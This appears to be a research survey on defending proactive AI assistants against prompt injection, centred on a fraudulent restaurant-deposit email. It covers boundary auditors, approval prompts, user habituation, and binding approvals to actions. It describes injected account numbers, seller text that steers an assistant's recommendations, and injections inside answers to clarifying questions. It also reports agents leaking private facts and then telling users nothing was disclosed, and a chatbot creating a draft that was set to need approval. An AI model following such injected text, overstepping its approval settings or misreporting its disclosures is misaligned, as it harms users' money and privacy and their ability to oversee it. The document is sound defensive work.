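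In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and let the auditor read the hostile text. They study attacks that unfold over several steps while the agent continues its normal work. In one example, an agent correctly issues two refunds. The response to the first contains a false note that an earlier refund never reached the customer. The agent checks the order and the amount against genuine records, then sends that earlier refund again, for $3,612.59. Its final report otherwise looks complete.

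Liu and colleagues call the moment before such an effect a boundary. The action at a boundary might change an outside system, alter stored data or deliver a result. The auditor receives

$$U_j = \langle I, P_j, b_j \rangle$$

where $I$ is the initial context, $P_j$ the recorded messages, tool calls and results so far, and $b_j$ the complete action about to run. It must answer "pass" or "block" without seeing what happens next.

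Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA) is an auditor that divides the agent's action into parts, such as the payee and the amount. For each part, a language model identifies which text supplied the value and which text led the agent to act. Ordinary code confirms that the quoted passages exist. PAA blocks the action if a source that an attacker could reach has had an unjustified effect on it and either pushes the decision without qualification or conflicts with other evidence.

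In the dinner case, PAA could trace the account number to the email and compare it with the original booking. AgentVisor and auto mode's classifier can't read the email, so they would miss a contradiction that appears only there. But if the auditor reads the email, the fraudster could fool it as well. Liu and colleagues exclude attacks on the auditor from their threat model, so their results don't measure this risk.

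The PAA evaluation covered 3,112 actions from 479 pairs of attacked and normal runs in Claude Code and Codex. The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditing model, alongside ARGUS, the strongest older auditor in the comparison.

| Auditor | Agent | Harmful actions blocked | Other actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | Claude Code | 86.1% | 6.0% |
| PAA | Codex | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| ARGUS | Claude Code | 44.1% | 32.5% |
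| ARGUS | Codex | 47.3% | 15.8% |

PAA is clearly better here but still misses about one harmful action in seven. Its advantage was less consistent when GPT-5.5 was the auditing model. The researchers also scored decisions on recorded runs, so they did not measure how many attacks PAA would stop in live use. AgentVisor's lower headline figure is not comparable. Its tests mostly used simpler attacks and counted how many succeeded, while Liu and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked.

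The auditors were scored as fail-open, meaning an action goes ahead unless the auditor blocks it. That suits a calendar change the user can undo, but for a payment, software should treat a missing or unclear answer as a refusal.

### Early and late checks

Late checks have more precise evidence, and they run less often. Suppose a check wrongly blocks 6% of harmless items. It would hide about 180 of 3,000 incoming messages from the assistant each month, but if it screened only five payments a month, it would cause about one unnecessary interruption every three months. A developer can therefore make a payment check much stricter than an input filter without making the assistant useless.

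But a check that runs after the assistant has read something can't undo the read. If the assistant has seen a bank statement, it might tell the restaurant that the user can't afford the deposit this month. Checks on the tool call and the network could both miss this message because it contains no account number or copied text and goes to someone the user already writes to. Boundary audits exclude read-only operations, so they would not have examined the decision to open the statement either.

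The connector should block data that the assistant never needs. It should also record who sent each message, because later stages may receive only a summary. Context assembly has to preserve that record and can filter out crude attacks, but it shouldn't be the last check before a payment.

The tool call is the right place to check exact parameters. For a payment, ordinary code should compare the payee and amount with the standing permission, then pass the same values to the payment service. A model-based auditor is useful for actions that fixed rules can't describe well, but its approval should not override a rule the code enforces.

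Limits on an assistant's authority should be attached to its credentials, and preferably enforced by an outside service. NebuSec's attack shows why. An attacker with full control of the user's VM can remove a spending limit stored there, but not one that the bank applies. Likewise, someone who steals a read-only mail token can't use it to send mail. The network exit should block unknown destinations by default, to catch leaks through routes that the developer didn't foresee.

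These checks can establish that the new deposit account number came from the email, that it differs from the one on the booking and that the user has never confirmed it, but not whether the restaurant has changed banks. The check on the tool call should hold the payment and send that question to the user with the evidence.

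## Approval: what a person can verify from a prompt

After the software pauses the deposit payment, the user has to decide whether to approve it. This step adds protection only if the user reads the prompt and can recognise a wrong payment from what it contains. Experiments published in 2026 cast doubt on whether users read prompts and whether they can spot such errors, though some also found ways to improve the prompt.

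### Five forms of approval

An assistant can involve its user at different moments and with different amounts of detail.

| Form | What the user sees | What the user decides | In the dinner case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after the fact | A report of a completed action | Whether to undo it | "I moved dinner to Friday." |
| Suggestion | An offer of help, often without details | Whether the assistant should pursue it | "Shall I sort out the deposit?" |
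| Per-action confirmation | One action that is ready to run | Whether to run it now | "Pay £200 to account 4471?" |
| Plan approval | A list of steps, before any of them runs | Whether the approach is right | "Move the calendar entry, tell the guests, pay the deposit." |
| Standing permission | A rule about a kind of action | Which later actions may run without a prompt | "Always allow restaurant deposits up to £200." |

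Notifying the user after an action works for a calendar entry but is too late for a bank transfer. A user who accepts a suggestion has agreed to a goal, so a payment that follows from it still needs its own confirmation. If the assistant reads the email containing the account number only after the user approves a plan, the plan can't include that number. Users know least about a particular case when they grant a standing permission, because they decide before the email exists.

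*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the answers that approval prompts allow in current products. The simplest prompts offer only "allow" and "deny". The most common commercial design also lets the user save the answer for the session or permanently, and each saved approval lets more actions run without a prompt. A user who clicks "always allow" to approve one deposit grants a standing permission, perhaps without noticing. Some tools also let the user edit an action's parameters before approving it, or send a plan back with comments.

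### Habituation

People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic measured this effect in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran.

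Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command they were asked to approve. The classifier behind auto mode, which reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

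In production, users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This isn't necessarily careless, because most prompts probably concern safe commands. The same users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, but the two rates aren't fully comparable because a developer may reject a plan simply to get a different design. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

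The study is limited as evidence about proactive assistants because it used a coding task and the testers had none of their own files or money at stake. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The planted command was visibly dangerous, whereas a prompt to pay a restaurant deposit looks ordinary. People might be even worse at judging the deposit prompt, or they might take more care because the money is theirs.

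Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of work people do in each. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

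Approval prompts can fail because they are uninformative as well as because there are too many of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a command such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

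Research on security warnings found similar behaviour long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of the main results. Few people notice or understand the permissions an app requests during installation. People tend to accept a consent dialog automatically when it resembles familiar boilerplate. But a field study of browser warnings found that design strongly affects how well they work, so habituation isn't a reason to give up on prompts.

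### Approval in everyday tasks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the assigned task. The prompts described every action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

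Participants used one of three designs: they approved every action, answered only the prompts that an automated reviewer passed to them, or set standing rules first. The rules covered spending, sending, deleting and private information, and each could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Design | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked | Prompts per person |
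|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 40.3% | 18.0 |
| Automated reviewer | 53.9% | 46.1% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 66.8% | 10.9 |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under this design, participants approved 133 at the time. They reported a high sense of control under all three designs, so that feeling did not indicate how well a design protected them.

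The 66.8% approval rate probably exaggerates the effect on individual decisions. Participants who chose "never" for private information, for example, received no prompt about the bank transactions, so they could not refuse them. The overall blocking rate includes these participants, but after statistical adjustment it was still about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action. The gap with the automated-reviewer group was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited some extra participants only for the standing-rules group.

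Participants in this study blocked far more unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did, possibly because the prompts described consequences instead of commands, but the tasks and dangers were too different for a direct comparison. Even with plain language and only 18 prompts, participants who had to review each action allowed about four in ten of those they hadn't asked for.

### True reasons for a seller's choice

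A careful reader can be misled even when every reason in a proposal is true. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a seller's text about its own product could give an otherwise honest assistant three kinds of direction:

- Target control kept the seller's product at the centre of the recommendation.
- Private binding told the assistant to connect the user's own needs and experiences with real features of the product.
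- Prospective support told it to offer help with the next step, such as preparing a checklist.

The tests covered 24 types of decision, each with two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, for 144 cases per condition. Every case had three products. The seller's product always met the user's basic requirements, but at the hardest level it was worse than the others. The assistant could make one proposal, and a language model playing the user gave one final answer.

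With GPT-5 as the assistant, the full attack raised authorisation rates for all six user models in every environment. The average increase was 77.4 percentage points in PARE, 47.0 in TGL and 33.7 in ProPerSim. When the product was the weaker choice, no simulated user authorised it without the attack, but between 50.0% and 89.6% did in PARE with the attack, depending on the model. Five other assistant models were also vulnerable, with average increases of 27 to 33 points.

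In one case, the user needed an API gateway, software that directs requests to an online service. Without the attack, the assistant recommended a product called Talo and advised against Rivo, which cost more and had weaker monitoring. Under the attack, it recommended Rivo, correctly explaining that Rivo would work with the user's existing policy files and avoid the kind of changes that had caused the user trouble before. It then offered to prepare the configuration, and the simulated user accepted.

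Wang and colleagues tested the components separately, with GPT-5 as both the assistant and the simulated user. The table gives the share of cases in which the simulated user authorised the seller's product.

| Directions in the seller's text | PARE | TGL | ProPerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Target control | 43.8% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| Target control and private binding | 79.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% |
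| Target control and prospective support | 34.0% | 25.7% | 45.1% |
| All three | 88.2% | 56.9% | 55.6% |

Personal reasons raised authorisation most in PARE and TGL. They probably had less effect in ProPerSim because its assistant already receives information about the user. Offers of help raised authorisation further, but only when combined with personal reasons. The pattern depends partly on the model. With Gemini 3 Pro as the assistant in PARE, offers of help raised authorisation more than personal reasons did.

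A replay experiment tested whether longer proposals explained the effect, and found that detail helped somewhat but an accurate personal match mattered more. The researchers took proposals from 43 cases and gave different versions to the simulated user without running the assistant again. Simulated users accepted a 446-word proposal with target control alone in 55.8% of cases. Cutting it to 239 words reduced acceptance to 18.6%, while expanding it to 970 words raised acceptance only to 60.5%. They accepted a 338-word proposal that correctly linked the product to the user's needs in 90.7% of cases. They rejected every proposal whose configuration did not match their needs, even a long one.

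The assistant sometimes asked again after a user refused. In 25 longer conversations with GPT-5 in both roles, the attack raised the share in which the user fully authorised the seller's goal from 8% to 24%. In four other model pairings, the change ranged from a 4-point fall to a 12-point rise. One simulated user refused to let a company publish a private thank-you message. Under the attack, the assistant asked the user to reconsider, saying that the quotation need not mention their employer. The user refused again, and the assistant accepted the decision.

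Real people might respond differently from these simulated users. They might already know the products or distrust a sales pitch, but they might also be in more of a hurry. The change in the assistant's behaviour is firmer evidence. In PARE, it recommended the seller's product in 42.9% of cases without the attack and 99.8% with it.

A user who checks such a proposal against their own preferences will find the reasons accurate. But they can't see that the seller's text directed the comparison, or that a rival would have suited them better. The same technique could support the fraudulent deposit. The assistant might point out that the dinner is for a friend's birthday and that losing the table would disappoint everyone. Both statements could be true, but the user couldn't tell from them who owns the account.

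### When the assistant asks a question

Asking for a missing detail instead of guessing usually reduces an assistant's mistakes, but *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that it can also make prompt injection more effective. The study adapted AgentDojo's simulated tasks into 728 scenarios and removed one necessary detail from each request, such as a recipient or a date, so that the agent had to ask for it. The answer contained both the missing detail and the attacker's instruction. For comparison, the study also gave agents the complete request and put the same instruction in an ordinary tool result.

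| Model | Attack success in a tool result | Attack success in the answer to a question |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Near zero | Near zero |

Pausing to ask explains only a small part of the increase. When the attack came through an ordinary tool result during the pause, success rose by no more than five points for the Gemini models and fell for some others. Most of the effect came from putting the attacker's instruction in the answer. The agent had requested the answer for its task, so it was more likely to treat everything in it as part of that task.

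Filtering suspicious text reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Flash from 35.7% to 27.0%, and restricting the available tools reduced it to 23.9%. Neither defence stopped every attack, because the agent still needed the legitimate part of the answer and the tools to act on it.

The attack requires hostile text to get into the answer. A user who types an account number from memory into a protected screen gives the attacker no way to insert any. But a user might paste a whole paragraph from the fraudulent email, or the assistant might collect the answer in a group chat where others can write. A safer prompt would offer a choice between the account on the booking and the one in the new email, and software would return only the selected value. This keeps instructions out of the answer, although the user can still choose the wrong account.

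### What an informative prompt contains

Hossain and colleagues tested how the content of a prompt changes people's decisions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor report.csv, a file it built from the full invoice records. The recipient and file name both look normal, so a prompt that describes only the final action hides the problem.

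Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| Content of the prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact parameters added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
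| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of reorganising them is uncertain, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. The study had only 20 people per design, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. Real users also meet far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers did, so they may become more habituated to the prompts.

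The more detailed prompts took at least twice as long to answer as the short description. Spending half a minute on a prompt is reasonable for an occasional payment, but users would soon resent it for every calendar change. An assistant therefore has to save detailed prompts for actions that justify the time.

For a payment, the prompt should take the exact amount and recipient from the pending action itself rather than from a description of it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page button labelled "Save draft" that sends 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary prompt copies the label and asks the user to approve saving a draft. The paper's system reads the real recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It displays them in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter them, and makes refusal the default.

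The prompt also needs to show where each parameter came from. The Verifiable Action Card compares the recipient and amount with the user's instruction and marks any that the user never mentioned. In a proactive episode there may be no instruction, so almost every parameter would be marked. A more useful label would identify the email that contained the value and its sender, and show whether the same value appears in an older, independent record.

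The prompt should make new or unusual details prominent. A first payment to an account matters more than the date of the dinner, which the user already expects to change. The prompt should also state whether the user can reverse the action. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, people care about whether they can reverse an action and work out afterwards what happened, as well as whether the action matches their wishes.

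The assistant's own explanation may still be useful, but it needs a separate place on the screen. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, put it in a box marked as untrusted, while trusted software writes the rest of the prompt. They tested the design with 15 language models acting as automated approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted version, but they refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test material.

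Irshad and colleagues report that their card cut attack success from 68–100% to zero, with 78% of legitimate tasks completed. In this test too, the approver was software, not a person. These tests show that a trusted prompt contains enough evidence to catch the attacks, but they don't show that tired people will use that evidence.

### Binding the approval to what runs

The gap between checking and executing affects approvals too, because the assistant could change the payment after the user agrees. European payment rules already address this problem for online payments. The code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

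Kodathala and colleagues apply the same principle to agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and if it covers exactly the action that runs. Their system works as follows:

1. A gateway on a separate machine receives the proposed action and converts it into a complete description $\Delta$ in a standard format.
2. The gateway creates the prompt from $\Delta$ and calculates a digest $h = H(\Delta)$, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the description changes.
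3. The user approves on a phone, which signs a message tied to $h$.
4. The gateway checks the signature and runs the stored action once, before the approval expires.

If the assistant later substitutes another account, the new description $\Delta'$ has a different digest and the old approval doesn't cover it. But the phone signs the digest without displaying what it stands for, so the user still depends on the gateway to render the prompt accurately. In the researchers' tests, the phone gave no measurable extra protection over a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine. The phone would matter more if an attacker took over that machine.

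Binding doesn't prevent an agent from wearing the user down with repeated requests. This tactic still succeeded against the full system 45% to 60% of the time when a simulated person decided whether to approve the requests. Kodathala and colleagues recommend limiting how often an agent can ask, merging duplicate requests and locking it out after repeated refusals. The user's refusal to pay the deposit should still apply when the fraudster's reminder arrives the next day.

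An approval that has not expired can still be out of date if, for instance, the user has cancelled the dinner. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) treats an approval as valid only while the facts it depends on remain true. When one service handles the approval and another carries out the action, it proposes an expiring, single-use reservation for the exact effect, which the second service uses up when it acts. For the dinner, the payment service would need confirmation that the booking still exists.

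A plan to "pay the deposit" is harder to bind to a specific payment because it doesn't include an account. If the plan were instead to "pay £200 to the account on the original booking", software could reject a payment to any other account, such as 4471. If the original account no longer works, the assistant should ask the user again, since changing the account makes it a different payment.

### Two prompts for the deposit

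A weak prompt might read:

> The restaurant has moved your dinner to Friday and needs the deposit today to keep your table. Shall I take care of it?
>
> **Yes** / Not now

The email is the only evidence for the change of date and the deadline, but the prompt's helpful wording presents the sender's claims as facts. The prompt also leaves out the amount and the account, and its prominent "Yes" makes agreeing the easiest response.

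A strong prompt would separate the payment from the calendar change. Trusted software would fill in the following fields from the pending payment and stored records:

| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send £200 by bank transfer. You may not be able to get it back. | Pending payment |
| Account | 4471 | Email received on Tuesday from an address that has not written to you before |
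| What is new | The original booking gives a different account, 8820. You have never paid 4471. | Booking confirmation and payment history |
| Not confirmed | No source apart from this email confirms the new account. | Software's check of stored records |
| Assistant's explanation (untrusted) | "The restaurant needs the deposit today to keep your table." | Written by the assistant after reading the email |

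The choices would be "Don't pay" (the default), "Call the restaurant" and "Pay £200 to account 4471". Approval would cover a single payment of that amount to that account and expire after a few minutes. There would be no "always allow" button, because confirming one payment gives no reason to trust the next new account.

The user can tell from this prompt that the account has changed and that the evidence comes from an unfamiliar sender. They can also decide whether they want to go to the dinner and judge whether the amount seems right. But they can't tell who owns account 4471, so the "Call the restaurant" button should dial the number on the original booking.

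## What each approval design requires of earlier stages

By the time the user reads a prompt about the deposit, the assistant has read the email and sent its text to a language model. It may also have searched the mailbox for the original booking, saved a note, drafted a reply and visited the restaurant's website. Refusing the payment does not undo any of this, so earlier stages have to control these actions, whichever form of approval comes later.

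### What the assistant reveals before it asks

An assistant can leak information about the user just by reading web pages, because what it knows about the user affects which pages it opens, and the website can log that choice. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, found that attacker-controlled sites could infer a user's questions and personal profile from an agent's browsing choices alone. The reconstructions had an F1 score of 0.89 for the concepts in a question and 0.80 for the facts in a profile, excluding the minority of cases in which the browsing gave the attacker nothing to interpret.

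Four existing defences, including FIDES, lowered these scores by at most 0.03, because the agent never sent private text that they could block. The researchers' own defence downloads everything a page links to, regardless of what the user needs, and lets the agent choose among the local copies. It cut both scores to 0.39 but needed more than four times as many page fetches. It hides the true facts among false ones, so the attacker still recovers most of the true ones.

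Agents also give information away when nobody is attacking. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents learned a private fact on one website and then did a task on another, with an instruction not to tell any website the user's personal details. One agent had read the user's trade union record and registered the user for a community event through the union, although registering without an organisation would have worked just as well. When agents carried a private fact, their choices matched it in 61.1% of sessions, a figure that includes any matches due to chance. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent then told the user it had disclosed nothing.

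In the dinner case, the restaurant's site might offer a general menu and an allergy menu. If the assistant opens the allergy menu because of a guest's condition, the restaurant learns something the guest told only the user. If the link in the email leads to a fraudster's site, the fraudster learns it instead.

Drafts can expose information too. The mail service stores a draft even if the user never sends it, and anyone who shares the mailbox can read it. A draft that quotes a bank statement therefore leaves a copy of the quoted text there. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although that action was set to "Needs approval". The chatbot said it had inferred permission from the user's prompt.

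One way to limit such leaks is to treat a web request as a possible disclosure once the assistant has read private data. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a guard that requires approval for such requests unless the destination is on an approved list, by replaying recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The guard would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could link to a particular action, compared with 18 for a rule based only on whether an action reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it raised the number of approval prompts from 1,895 to 1,904. The increase would probably be larger for a proactive assistant, which has read private mail before almost every web visit.

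### What counts as reversible

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats valid format, permission and reversibility as three independent guarantees. A deposit could have a correctly formatted account number and fall within the user's spending limit, yet be impossible to recover.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. The system has a full record of that state.
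2. Whoever is undoing the action can already write the old state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A bank transfer fails the second condition, because getting the money back depends on the bank or the recipient. A sent reply fails the third, because deleting the assistant's copy doesn't make the recipient forget it.

Undoing an action can also cause new damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they recovered the original text but erased edits that someone had made after the agent's change. An assistant should therefore restore only the fields it altered, and only if they still hold the values it wrote.

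Reversibility is often a matter of degree. *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a graded reversibility score before the tool call runs. Cancelling a restaurant reservation, for example, is easy to reverse on a quiet Tuesday but may not be on a Saturday.

### The required guarantees

The table sets out what must already hold when each form of approval takes effect.

| Form | Collection | Provenance | Candidate actions | Permissions | Reversibility |
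|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after the fact | Only sources the user allowed beforehand | A log that links the change to the message behind it | No messages, payments or publications | A fixed list of actions the user can undo | Essential, and the notice must arrive in time |
| Suggestion | No revealing searches or web visits during preparation | The sender's claims marked as claims | Details may be missing, but nothing runs | Read access and private drafts only | Essential for all preparatory work |
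| Per-action confirmation | Independent evidence for the details that matter | A source for every parameter | Exact parameters and few prompts | A gate has already blocked forbidden actions | Optional, but the prompt must describe it correctly |
| Plan approval | Later reading cannot add steps | Labels on values that the assistant fills in later | Every step listed, with limits on unknown values | Only the approved steps can run | Known for each step, with permanent steps as late as possible |
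| Standing permission | The sender's address, recorded on arrival | Labels that software can read and that survive summarising | Every restricted value in a field that code can check | Machine-checkable limits, stored outside the model's notes | Essential unless the limits keep losses acceptable |

A notice after the fact protects the user only if they can still put things right. *GoEX* (2024) proposed letting people review the results of actions instead of approving each one beforehand, which it said requires a way to undo actions and limit damage. For instance, the software could copy an email before deleting it. However, *Always-On Agents* found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and ways to reverse outside effects such as payments were rarer still. For now, notifying users afterwards suits only a few kinds of action.

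When the assistant makes a suggestion, the main risk is the work it did beforehand, because the user can't object to searches they don't know about. Preparation should therefore leave no trace outside the assistant. The suggestion should attribute the request to the email. If the user accepts, the assistant may collect the details, but any payment should go back through the permission check as a new candidate action.

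Per-action confirmation depends on accurate parameters, since even a careful reader will approve the wrong payment if the prompt shows the wrong account. It also depends on records of where data and files came from. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor as a gate, with and without the links showing which data an agent had used to build each file. Without those links, unauthorised actions went through in 18 of 120 hostile runs, up from 6.

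The system also has to keep prompts rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited, so prompts about routine actions leave less of it for dangerous ones. This is a modelling result, but it is consistent with the decline Anthropic measured over long sessions. The rules Waghmare and Sufi tested would have produced about 1.6 prompts per harmless run. At that rate, an assistant that handled 30 events a day would prompt the user 47 times.

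Deciding which actions should require approval is hard because people disagree about risk. When reviewers labelled 125 actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a person. It also cites work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

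A plan must put its steps in a sensible order as well as list them all. Some systems record a compensating action for each change to an outside service and run it if the plan fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that this works only if such actions exist and succeed. Suppose the plan is to tell the guests about Friday and then pay. If the email turns out to be false, a second message can correct the first, but some guests may already have changed their arrangements, so the call to the restaurant should come before both steps.

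Under a standing permission, nobody reviews each action, so software has to decide from exact values. Code can check "up to £200 to account 8820" but not "reasonable deposits". Of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, 12 enforce permissions deterministically, meaning that a model's judgement does not decide the outcome. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Commercial products generally did better on this point, but the researchers found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw an old session's access to a folder.

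The limits also have to be stored where the model can't rewrite them. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies the summaries that agents write for themselves when a history grows too long. In one case, the software had rejected a request to publish to the wrong place, but the summary recorded this as a rule that publishing needed approval. The agent that continued from the summary asked for confirmation in all four runs. When the summary was edited to say that no approval was necessary, it asked in none. The original error only caused extra questions, but an error in the other direction could give the assistant a permission the user never granted.

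### How two checks combine

The following calculation is illustrative. If an assistant forms $n$ hostile candidate actions a year, a gate stops a share $g$ of them and a reviewer catches a share $h$ of the rest, the expected number that get through is

$$N = n(1-g)(1-h)$$

The table assumes 20 hostile candidates a year. It uses two catch rates for the reviewer, 13.6% from Anthropic's test of dangerous commands and 75.8% from the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

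| Share stopped by the gate | Reach the reviewer | Get through if the reviewer catches 13.6% | Get through if the reviewer catches 75.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | about 1.7 | about 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.2 | about 0.17 | about 0.05 |

With the weaker reviewer, improving the gate from 90% to 99% cuts the expected number from 1.7 a year to about one every six years. To match that with the 90% gate, the reviewer would have to catch more than 91% of the hostile actions shown to them.

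A reviewer's overall catch rate may be too high to use for $h$, because the reviewer's errors may not be independent of the gate's. In Anthropic's results, testers refused only 5.2% of the dangerous commands that its classifier missed, less than half their overall rate. Some commands presumably look harmless to both people and software. With $h$ at 5.2%, about 1.9 of the two hostile actions that pass the 90% gate would also get past the reviewer.

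The two checks are even less independent when one compromised model writes both the action and its justification. Suppose the fraudulent email takes control of the model, which then fills in account 4471 and writes, "The restaurant confirmed its new bank details by phone." If the gate and the user both rely on this explanation, both approve the payment, so the attacker has to fool only the model. The checks might work well against ordinary mistakes and still stop almost none of these attacks.

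Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver that decides from the agent's explanation whenever it can see one. Showing the true action in a trusted part of the prompt did not protect this approver unless the system also removed the explanation. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for a similar reason. To be a useful second check, the user also needs evidence not written by the model, such as the account number on the original booking.

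### Can a good approval screen replace earlier checks?

A developer could reasonably accept weaker earlier checks and rely on a clear approval screen, because strict checks also block legitimate work and the user often knows things the software doesn't. Hossain and colleagues found that their gate reduced completed harmless runs from 104 to 100 out of 120 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for another. When the monitor's records were incomplete, blocking every uncertain action cut completion to 76.7%. Their best prompt more than halved approval of harmful requests compared with a short description.

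But without a person, the gate still reduced the number of hostile runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. These tests used two small models and different cases from those in the study of prompts, so the results aren't directly comparable.

The better prompt also depended on earlier stages, because in real use a monitor would have to work out the consequences that the prompt describes. In the study, these descriptions were always correct. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. A user would be unlikely to notice a violation the monitor missed, because the prompt would look ordinary. Even with correct descriptions, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests that depended on a chain of several steps, the same number as with a plain log.

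*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception by a compromised agent, and it recommends making verification easy. Verification is easy when, for example, the user has just agreed with friends to move dinner to Friday and the assistant asks, "Move dinner from Thursday to Friday at 8?" The user can answer from memory, and a wrong answer takes seconds to correct. If such prompts are rare enough for the user to read them, a good approval screen can make up for a less reliable input filter.

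The argument for weaker checks therefore holds for actions that are rare, easy to understand and reversible, when the user already knows the relevant facts. Even then, it doesn't justify looser limits on data collection, because the assistant reads the data before the approval prompt appears.

### The calendar, the reply and the deposit

The assistant can update the calendar and notify the user afterward if the message comes from the address that confirmed the booking. It should keep the old date and time and offer a button that restores them without deleting notes the user has added since. The notice has to arrive before Thursday, because restoring the entry won't help a user who has already missed the dinner.

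If the calendar entry includes guests, changing it may also email them. Waghmare and Sufi classify a change that incidentally sends notifications by how easily the change itself can be reversed, which would understate this update's risk to the guests. The assistant should update the user's own copy first and ask before notifying anyone.

The user needs to confirm the reply's exact text and recipient before the assistant sends it. *Parallax* (2026) notes that sent emails may be impossible to reverse and recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. Until the user agrees, the draft should stay in private storage, and the assistant should not open links or load images from the email. The model should never receive the bank statement for this task, since a reply about a dinner doesn't require it.

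A user could give standing permission for a narrower reply, such as sending only the sentence "Thank you, we have noted the new date" to the address that confirmed the booking. Software can check both the wording and the recipient. The permission should not extend to an unfamiliar address, because a fraudster could learn from even this sentence that the dinner is real.

Approving the deposit requires the most from earlier stages. The connector has to record the sender, memory must not store 4471 as the restaurant's account, and the payment check has to compare it with the account on the original booking, 8820. Since the numbers differ, the software should hold the payment until the user calls the restaurant.

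If the restaurant confirms the change, the user can approve this one payment to account 4471. The software can also record that the user confirmed the account by phone, and when. A standing permission limited to confirmed accounts could then cover the next deposit. If the restaurant knows nothing about the change, the software should block the account.
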